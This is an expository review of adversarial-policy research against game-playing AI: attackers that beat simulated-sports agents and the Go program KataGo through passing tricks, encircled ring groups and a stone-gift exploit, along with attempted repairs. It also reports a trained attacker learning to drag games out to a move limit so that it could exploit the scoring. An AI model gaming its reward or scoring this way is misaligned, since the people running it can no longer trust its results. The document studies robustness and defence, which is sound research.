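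The blindfolded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary must have beaten the sighted runner by changing what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way. The same network could have avoided nearly all of those losses by ignoring its opponent.

Hiding the opponent from the runner is a poor fix, because the runner then does much worse against a normal blocker. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, since it could ignore whatever didn't help. The runner had learned to respond to its opponent's body but hadn't learned when to ignore it.

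The 86% is a lower bound on how often an opponent can make the runner lose. The runner and its normal opponent were not in equilibrium, since the blocker could gain 39 percentage points by changing only its own policy.

### Unfamiliar opponents that mostly lost

Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. The runner's unfamiliarity with strange opponents therefore explains very little of the adversary's 86% win rate. The adversary had found particular movements that made the runner fail.

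In Kick and Defend, by contrast, these two opponents won as many as 30–50% of games. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of these wins could be due to bad shots. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, found that a blindfolded kicker scored in 94–97% of games against adversarial goalkeepers, which make no real attempt to block the ball. The kicker can evidently hit an undefended goal, so merely seeing a strange goalkeeper probably causes many of its failures in this game.

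The victims also coped fairly well with some physical disturbances, at least when they had no opponent to react to. Bansal and colleagues put a sumo wrestler in simulated wind, which it had never trained in, and replaced its observations of an opponent with zeros. At the weakest of five wind strengths, it stayed up for an average of 372 of 500 possible steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95.

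Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in each victim's network, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, while the victim played a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to calculate how probable the activations produced by other opponents were. Those produced by the adversary were the least probable, but those produced by the random opponent were only slightly more probable. Since the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend, unusual activations can't be enough to make a victim lose. In Sumo Humans, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activations about as improbable as the random opponent's. The measurements confirm that the adversary puts the network into an unusual state, but they do little to explain why the victim then falls.

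Another hypothesis was that an adversary with more joints has more ways to confuse its victim. The adversary's joint positions supply 24 of the numbers the victim observes in Sumo Humans, but only 15 in Sumo Ants. The attack did much worse with ants, which fits the hypothesis. However, an ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, so it is also more stable in general. Filan suggested matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim to separate the two explanations. Gleave thought it a good experiment, but the team had not run it because they wanted to attack players that someone else had trained.

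Gleave's best guess was that the agents lost because self-play rewards using any cue that helps against the usual opponent, even if the cue is unreliable. For example, a kicker might learn to predict a goalkeeper's dive from the way it faces, and step the other way. A goalkeeper on the ground can twist its limbs far beyond anything seen in normal play, and the kicker may then react so strongly that it loses its balance. Gleave said nobody had a good understanding of what was happening.

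The assumption that good opponents stay on their feet indicated roughly where to look for an attack, but it took a search to find the movements that worked. Someone working from the assumption alone might have suggested an opponent that lies down, but the most obvious version, a motionless body, loses over 99% of games to the runner. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) thought it would be difficult to find the worst case by hand, because the adversaries don't look like challenging opponents to a person.

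### A changed rule in sumo

A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary can't lie on the ground and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues changed a rule of the wrestling game. The victims had trained on a version in which the game was a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it, but in the attack study that wrestler lost. This let an adversary win without contact, as in the other games. The change also looks like a broken rule, since the victims lost under scoring they had never trained with.

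The change matters less for the victim than it seems. Bansal and colleagues gave both wrestlers −1,000 points for a tie, the same as for a loss, so a victim that fell untouched lost 1,000 points in training too and had just as much reason to stay up. The opponent's incentive did change, because a training opponent also lost 1,000 points if the victim fell untouched, whereas the adversary was rewarded for it. The victims had therefore never faced an opponent with a reason to make them fall that way.

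The new rule may still have inflated the adversary's score. Gleave and colleagues don't separate falls before contact from falls after it, but Guo and colleagues repeated the 2019 attack with the tie rule in place. In one test the adversary won 35% of games, lost 34% and tied 31%. If every tie had been an untouched fall by the victim, the changed rule would have raised the adversary's share to 66%. The increase would be smaller if any games tied because time ran out or the adversary fell. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88%, because Guo and colleagues chose the victim that did best against the attack.

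Their blindfold test is a bigger problem for the sumo result. When the victim could not see the adversary, it lost about as often as before (32% against 35%), and its wins dropped from 34% to 12%. In You Shall Not Pass, the same test had nearly eliminated the runner's losses. So there is little sign that this wrestler lost because of what it saw. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) suggests that a kneeling body may just be hard to knock over, and describes a later adversary that kneels on both knees and dodges attacks. These tactics are unusual in wrestling, but they are closer to playing the game well than lying on the ground in front of a runner.

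Guo and colleagues found a clearer exploit of the tie rule in Sumo Ants. Their attack maximises the adversary's reward minus the victim's, which changes the value of a tie:

| Result for the adversary | Its own reward | Its reward minus the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +1,000 | +2,000 |
| Tie | −1,000 | 0 |
| Loss | −1,000 | −2,000 |

Turning a loss into a tie gains an adversary 2,000 points if its objective is the difference between its own reward and its opponent's, but nothing if its objective is its own reward alone. The researchers' adversary learned to jump to the ground before its opponent touched it, and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Blindfolding the victim made almost no difference, and neither did retraining it on any of the mixtures of normal and adversarial games the researchers used. The victim's policy has little effect on the result because, under the rules, an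 adversary can get a tie by jumping.

This attack was predictable from the rules. The penalty for ties was meant to make both wrestlers fight, but it only works on an opponent that optimizes its own score.

### Retrained victims and new adversaries

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's wins from about 86% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner that trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each game, kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker's wins rose from just under half to 57%.

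They then froze each retrained runner and trained new adversaries against it from scratch. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, so by win rate the retraining did not protect against an adaptive attack. They also beat the original runner. But unlike the original adversary, they won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave took this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, because confusing it no longer seemed to be enough. That is plausible, but a test of how often any runner could avoid being tripped would make it more convincing. Gleave and colleagues proposed repeating the process with a growing pool of opponents, a form of population-based training.

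After retraining against Guo and colleagues' own, stronger adversary, a runner avoided defeat in 93% of games against that adversary and 94% against one trained by the older method. A kicker retrained against the older attack was less well protected against the newer one, avoiding defeat in only 35% of games, compared with 73% against the older attack. All these adversaries were trained before the victims were retrained, so the high percentages don't show whether the retrained victims would withstand a new attack.

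Attacks on these games kept improving. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model, GPT-4o, write the adversary's reward function. In each round it proposed four versions, the researchers trained an attacker on each, and the model used the results of the best one to write the next four. After four rounds, they trained the attacker further on the moments when a mistake by the victim would be most costly. Their success rates were:

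| Game | 2019 method | Guo and colleagues' method | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 91% |

The 51% for the older method in You Shall Not Pass is far below the original 86%. One likely reason is that the 86% came from the best of five training runs. Guo and colleagues, who averaged over six runs, also got about 51%.

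The reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent. Some of the increase in the attack's success rate may therefore come from better wrestling rather than from exploiting a deeper flaw.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the timing of a mistake matters by forcing the victim to take random actions at some moments. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner failed in 52% of games without interference, 57% when they picked the moments at random, and 79% when they picked the same number of moments with their method for finding critical ones. The runner could tolerate random errors at most moments, but not at a few critical ones. This test changes the victim's actions directly, which an ordinary opponent can't do, so it measures how sensitive the victim is to errors, not how easily an opponent could cause them.

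None of these victims was an expert by human standards. Gleave told Filan that the kickers were "not about to win the World Cup" and the team had yet to attack a state-of-the-art policy. He expected such an attack to work on a neural network playing alone but to be much harder against a program that also searches ahead, such as the Go program KataGo, because the attacker would have to keep fooling it even after its search had reached the consequences of a bad move.

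## Go programs beaten through passing and encircled groups

Search made KataGo harder to beat, as Gleave had predicted, but it did not stop every attack. In 2022 Gleave, Tony Wang and others trained attackers against KataGo and found two that worked. One gets KataGo to pass too early, but fails once KataGo searches even a few dozen positions per move. The other captures a ring-shaped group of stones and still wins most games when KataGo searches ten million positions per move.

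### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even if it is still on the board.

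Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. In most of the games described here, White also got 6.5 points for moving second.

The Tromp-Taylor rules are a common version of the computer scoring described earlier, which counts dead stones instead of removing them. Suppose Black has surrounded 60 points, and there is a hopeless white stone on one of them. Human players would remove the stone and give Black all 60. Under Tromp-Taylor, White gets a point for the stone and nobody gets the other 59, because that empty area touches both colours. Black could have avoided this by capturing the stone before passing.

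### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network takes in a board position and the rules in force. Its two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play straight from the move probabilities, which is what playing "without search" means. Normally it first runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, runs the network there, and adds the result to the tree. At each of KataGo's own turns along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

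V + α × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average winning estimate over the positions already examined after that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined from this point on, n is the number of those that come after the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far, while the second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has barely tried. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the replies that are worst for KataGo. The number of positions examined before a move is called the number of visits.

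In self-play training, KataGo's network learns to predict the moves its search favours and the result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that this training would take a single V100 graphics processor at least 15,881 days, or about 43 years. They also estimate that this version plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when its search uses more than 128 visits.

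### Training the attackers

As in the simulated sports, the victim stayed frozen while the attacker learned. The attacker was a smaller KataGo-style program that began with random play. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network. The attacker was playing KataGo rather than a copy of itself, so Wang and colleagues changed its search to take the predicted replies from KataGo's network. This requires gray-box access, meaning that the attacker can run the network on any position but can't see its weights.

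These predictions treat KataGo as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues also built a more faithful version, which runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the attacker's tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, that takes about 4,096 times as much computation, so they trained with the version without this search.

An attacker that starts out playing at random loses nearly every game to KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The same problem stopped the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues started their attackers against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. They also used KataGo's training method, which trains the attacker's network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so the attacker could learn even from games it lost.

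### The passing attack

The first attacker takes one corner and leaves stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo has surrounded nearly everything. KataGo passes, and the attacker then passes too, which ends the game. The attacker scores its corner, while its scattered stones stop KataGo from scoring most of the area around them.

This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move in each game, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so these positions aren't too hard for a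 neural network to judge.

To check that passing was the cause, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside completely secure territory. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games.

Many Go players were unimpressed by the attack. KataGo would have won easily under human scoring. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on the forum of the Online Go Server, one player wrote that the first version of the study, which contained only this attack, had mostly deserved the harsh criticism it received. Some critics suspected that KataGo passed early because it had learned to play as people do or was configured to. KataGo does have such settings, including one that encourages it to pass when the game looks finished.

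Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched those settings off. KataGo had trained under randomly varied rules, all with automatic scoring, and its network receives the current rules as input. The exact rules used in the attack were at least as common in training as any other set. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told them that these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 20% if rule sets with only irrelevant differences are included.

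The reply shows that the attack broke no rule of the simulator, since KataGo lost under scoring it had trained with and that its network received as an input. The critics are still right that the attack has little to do with how people play Go, since anyone who tried it under human scoring would lose. The attack also depends on KataGo using little or no search. With eight visits, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the attacker's usual search, but 88% to the more faithful one. With 32 visits or more, it was safe from both.

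Timbers and colleagues' attack on an AlphaZero agent, described earlier, also relied on the agent passing when it should have played on. The attack won 90% of games against the agent without search and 65% when the agent had 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the agent with 800 visits played at a level between that of the 300th-best human player and slightly above that of the best. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against an agent that searched, while the passing attacker had trained only against KataGo without search, so the results don't establish that KataGo's search protected it better than AlphaZero's did.

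Two teams found the same kind of mistake in two separately trained programs, which suggests that the cause is self-play under computer scoring, not a quirk of KataGo. Wang and colleagues think the mistake happens because the attacker's games are very unlike those in self-play. Results from some scripted opponents support this. An unpatched KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and to one that played random moves near the edge. With the patch against early passing, it lost to neither. Edge moves were the best scripted attack against the fully trained network. They won only 45% of games when KataGo played Black and almost none when it played White, because the attacker usually needed White's 6.5 extra points to win.

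Random, unfamiliar moves were therefore enough to expose much of the passing weakness. The trained attacker was more reliable, winning with either colour and often by more than 50 points.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo. The attacker learned to capture large groups that connect back to themselves in a loop.

In one typical game, KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20 the attacker started a small group in one quarter of the board that any strong player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the attacker gradually surrounded the ring. This took more than 100 moves, throughout which KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played Go for a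 few months might find. After move 189 it was too late to save them. In most games like this, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The attack breaks no rule and doesn't depend on how anyone counts dead stones, because the ring really does come off the board. It also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
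|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so few people would run KataGo with more.

More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them. But the attacker adapted as its training continued against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. In its games against the ten-million-visit version, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture, compared with 6.4 in games between an earlier attacker and a KataGo with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, even a billion visits produced a losing move.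 A likely reason is that the search relies on the network's estimates. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search uses few visits on ways to save it, and the error shows up only if the search reaches the capture.

The last two rows of the table probably understate the danger, because the attacker was still predicting the replies of a KataGo that doesn't search. The attacker lost nine of the 50 games against the million-visit version, and in five of those it blundered from a winning position. When Wang and colleagues retried these five positions and had the attacker assume some search when predicting KataGo's replies, it found the right move each time, in two cases with only ten simulated visits.

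Unlike the passing weakness, this one did not show up against opponents that merely played strangely. The scripted attacks (random moves, edge moves, a spiral, and mirroring KataGo's moves) almost never beat the patched KataGo, even when it played without search.

Training the cyclic attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet the attacker remained a weak player overall. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On KGS, a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which put it at some disadvantage in these games. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the attacker also did poorly against some older versions of KataGo.

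One of those older versions, from early in KataGo's training, was harder to beat with the ring attack than the finished program. The researchers' Go expert doesn't think the early version understood the danger. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but Tony Wang pointed out in a discussion of the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best in the world. The attacker was also still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing. In the same discussion, Wu reported that Leela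 Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged the ring positions he gave them.

People transferred the method to other programs better than the attacker did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits. According to *Human games*, the team's collection of these matches, he also won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against the strongest program then playing on KGS. He lost the other game because he was too far behind elsewhere, although he captured the ring as planned. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

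Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the strong Chinese program Fine Art. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's summary, describes the strategy as simple enough to teach to another person. By contrast, nobody could have worked out by hand the movements that won for the fallen blocker in the simulated sports. Pelrine could learn the Go attack because it is a plan that works from many positions rather than an exact sequence of moves.

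### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu's explanation is that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that fails when a group forms a ring. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone might receive a total of three from its eastern neighbour, add one liberty of its own, and pass four to the west.

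This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the total can keep going round and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring with five liberties is in a race with an enemy group that has eight. The ring will run out first and die, but if the total goes round twice, it comes to ten and the ring looks safe. To count correctly, the network would need to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt appear naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play gave the network almost no training in this. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, but a few layers are enough to recognise them as a shape.

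The essay's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supports his view, since KataGo handles inside liberties unless there is a large ring. On the Online Go Server forum, *Potential rank inflation on OGS* records another suggestion, that KataGo mistakes the inside of the ring for an eye and overlooks the living enemy stones there. If so, KataGo should also misjudge positions where its stones surround a living enemy group without quite connecting, but it judged such positions correctly in Wu's tests.

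Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without affecting the safety of any group or the best next move, and changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake. The researchers also found that a few of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions. Those channels did not respond this way when the researchers changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. These measurements help to locate the error, but they don't show that the network is counting liberties twice.

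The attacker also won only on boards 12×12 or larger. This fits Wu's distinction between small and large rings, although a small board may just have too little room to surround a ring.

Wu said he was over 70% confident in the general idea, which combines the convolutional design with the shortage of examples. The evidence supports the role of the shortage more strongly than that of the design. KataGo's predictions about rings changed dramatically within two months after its developers began starting a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games from ring positions. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The team later built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that isn't limited to passing information between neighbours, and the same attack beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, concludes that convolutional networks are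 not the root cause. The transformer could still have learned the same faulty shortcut, since it too saw few rings.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the attacks

Someone who knew only how KataGo trained could have guessed that passing was a risk. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a single pass can turn a huge lead into a loss, and two copies of a strong program rarely leave dozens of hopeless stones on the board, so self-play would rarely expose the problem. The guess would have been easy to test, because a program that plays random moves takes minutes to write and would have beaten the quarter-trained network every time. But the prediction would have applied only to KataGo without search, which few people play against.

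At least one person knew about the misjudgement behind the cyclic attack before anyone trained an attacker. In a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu wrote that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on rings a couple of years earlier and found that they had "tons of trouble" with them. He learned this by trying out positions, not by deducing it from the training setup. Wang and colleagues hadn't heard of the weakness until their attacker found it. They report that nobody knew a player could exploit it consistently, and people had been using KataGo since 2019 without doing so.

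To pick out rings in advance, someone would have needed a theory of how the network judges a group, such as Wu's, as well as the knowledge that rings are rare in self-play. Many shapes are rare in self-play, and KataGo handles most of them well enough, as it did with the spirals and mirror images. Someone with such a theory could have drawn a ring, broken it by changing one stone, and compared KataGo's two evaluations in a few seconds.

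KataGo can misjudge a position that no opponent could reach in a real game. The project grew out of such a position, which Michael Dennis built by hand. Black can win it with a strategy that any human player could follow, yet when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. Nothing like that position would come up in a real game, but rings do, because an opponent can get KataGo to build one by giving away most of the board.

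## Attempts to repair Go programs

KataGo's early passing was much easier to repair than its misjudgement of rings. Wang and colleagues' patch stopped the passing attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside secure territory. The patch does not change the network, which presumably still wrongly predicts a win in games that passing would lose.

A rule was enough because every loss came from the same move, a pass, and a simple program can check whether territory is secure. Refusing to pass also does little harm beyond lengthening the game, because Tromp-Taylor scoring lets players fill in their own territory without losing points.

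KataGo loses a ring over dozens of moves, most of which would be sensible if the ring were safe, so a programmer can't fix the weakness by forbidding a single move. A rule would have to recognise when a ring is in danger, which is the judgement that KataGo gets wrong. People can defend simply by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) estimates that an amateur can find the right defence virtually every time. But even an amateur has to notice when the capture becomes urgent, so attempts to repair this weakness have tried to improve the network's judgement.

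Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, Gleave and Pelrine, tested three such repairs by training new attackers against each repaired program, with the same gray-box access as before. Some attackers started from the original ring attacker. Others started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, which made them more likely to find a new attack.

### Practice from hand-made positions

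KataGo's developers had begun their own repair in December 2022 by adding self-play games that started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. At first these made up 0.08% of games. Go players online then found other versions of the attack, and the developers added those too. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%.

The repair failed against an adaptive attack. Tseng and colleagues trained the original attacker further against a repaired network, raising the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% with 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

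The attack still worked when KataGo searched more. One retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had left the attacker fewer ways to win. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack against KataGo with 512 visits. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he succeeded by choosing a last threat against the ring that was also an ordinary, valuable capture.

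In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attacker to KataGo's training, and by May the attacker's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built bigger, longer rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network playing at 65,536 visits. Its extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 1,098 for the attacker it replaced, and it was still improving when they stopped. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with the same method on his third attempt, even though KataGo had 4,096 visits.

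Training on the new positions stopped the attackers they came from, but a different ring was no harder to find. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general principle, since this much practice might have been expected to help more if the only problem were a lack of examples. Making such games a larger share of the training might still have worked, but it could also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play.

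### The gift attack

An attacker that started with no training on rings found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, which brings a dead group back to life.

1. KataGo has a stone beside one of the attacker's dead groups. It adds a second stone next to the first, which gains nothing.
2. The attacker plays one stone and captures both.
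3. KataGo wants to capture that one stone in return, but this would put the board back exactly as it was before step 1. The "positional superko" rule, which prevents endless repetition, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, no matter whose turn it is.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker uses its next move to give its group a second eye.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it gave away pairs of stones several times without harm. The attacker then made one eye at the top of the board, and when KataGo gave away another pair there at move 344, the attacker's dead group survived. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the attacker won by 10.5 points.

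This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo. It didn't rely on a rule missing from the simulator, since KataGo had trained with superko rules and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. The gift would have been pointless even without superko. The ring repair doesn't seem to have caused the problem, because KataGo's developer later found that older networks also misjudged these positions.

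More search is a good defence against this attack. The attacker's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only if KataGo rates the area as important enough to play there but doesn't search it closely enough to find the disaster a few moves later. A ring attack doesn't depend on this, because the capture can come too many moves later for the search to reach.

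During training, the gift attacker also learned to exploit its own simulator. To save time, Tseng and colleagues ended training games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The attacker learned to prolong games until they reached this limit, and the researchers worried that it would end games while it was ahead that it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to 0% when they made the penalty larger than the one for a normal loss.

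### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next gave KataGo much more practice, this time against attackers that adapted to it. They started with the unrepaired 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Then they froze KataGo and trained the attacker against it.

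KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games with 256 visits, and it kept beating the older ones. Its ordinary play got slightly worse. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of games to the version it had started from, though it was still much better than any human.

The ninth attacker, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every attacker in the series used rings, but with different stones inside them. One left a very large group inside, some used small groups in territory that the attacker had claimed first, and the last settled on a compact diamond. A person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

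The attacker always had the last turn, so a tenth round of training might have stopped it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained a separate attacker without access to the earlier versions of the repaired program. It began with no knowledge of rings but still ended up using one, which suggests that rings remained the easiest weakness to find. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

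The attack used "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. These are normally secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing at the other. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring containing several such joints, surrounded it, and threatened to split one of them. KataGo connected the joint, which filled the ring's last liberty, and lost the ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

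Another attacker, trained from the original ring attacker, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passed on its first few moves. When it did this as Black, KataGo could have passed too and won immediately on White's extra points, but a setting meant to prevent careless passes stopped KataGo from doing so. With that setting off, the attack no longer worked as Black. Tseng and colleagues expect the attacker would then have learned some other ring attack.

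The experiment also made some versions of KataGo look more secure than they were. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions they were trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat all of those versions, even when they had 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining a method that only partly worked.

### Why attacks took 18 times as much computing power

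Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 days and training KataGo took 282, a ratio of about 18 to one. In the fourth round, Tseng and colleagues spent 420 of the attackers' V100 days on training against partly trained versions of KataGo, which they later thought they could have skipped. Without that training, the ratio would have been about 17 to one.

The main reason is that KataGo had an easier task. It already played Go extremely well and faced a fixed opponent that repeated the same attack, so almost every game contained an example of what it had to learn to counter. In the first round, its results stopped improving after 14 of the 61 days. An attacker has to find a plan that works, and it rarely wins at first. It usually starts against KataGo with little search and moves on to harder versions as it improves, but each increase in KataGo's search means that every training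 game takes more computing power. For the bamboo-joint attacker, going from 256 visits to 1,024 took slightly more than four times as much computing power.

In this experiment, the defender had to find an attack and then train KataGo against it, while an outsider only had to find one attack that KataGo had not been trained against. The defender therefore did not have an 18-to-one advantage.

### Go programs built on transformers

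The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test Wu's theory that the convolutional design makes KataGo miscount a ring's liberties. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on games it played against itself. They estimate that it matches the best humans with 32,768 visits and exceeds them with 65,536.

Without further training, the original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer program with 512 visits. That rate is low, but the attacker loses to human beginners. After further training, it won 78% of games against the program with 65,536 visits. Pelrine also used a ring to beat the program and found it the easiest of his targets in this study.

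Tseng and colleagues then hand-built a ring position that Black should win on an 11×11 board. With 512 visits, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%. The program judged the ring correctly with 2,048 visits, so more search could fix the error on a board this small.

The weakness therefore doesn't depend on a convolutional network, although a different design might still help. A much deeper transformer might do better, but Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper one would. If the network were too shallow to process a whole ring, it should have defended well on small boards, yet the attacker still won on 13×13. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker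 as self-play made it stronger, and so did a convolutional network trained similarly for comparison.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) report that ResTNet, a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, plays better than a convolutional network of similar size and makes fewer errors on a fixed set of ring positions, although it still gets some wrong. Changing the design may therefore help a little, but a fixed set of positions is an easier test than an attacker that adapts to the program. KataGo's own repair also looked successful until someone trained a new attacker.

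The transformer program also had a weakness that KataGo's developers had repaired in KataGo. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes two games between the program and Ryan Li, a professional. Li won the first after playing the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening, and lost the second after agreeing to avoid it. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same opening, and its developers corrected this with hand-made positions, which the transformer program never saw. This method had failed for rings but worked here, perhaps because an opening follows a limited number of sequences in one corner, while a ring can take almost any shape.

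### Reasons for optimism

KataGo can quickly learn to stop a known attack. After the developers added positions from the gift attack to its training, the attacker's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. This would require more efficient ways to find varied attacks, or a program that learns more from each one. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents and letting a program keep learning while people try to attack it.

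Repaired programs are also harder to beat when they search more. The table shows how often several attackers won with less and more search.

| Program | Attacker | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (unrepaired) | Original ring attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
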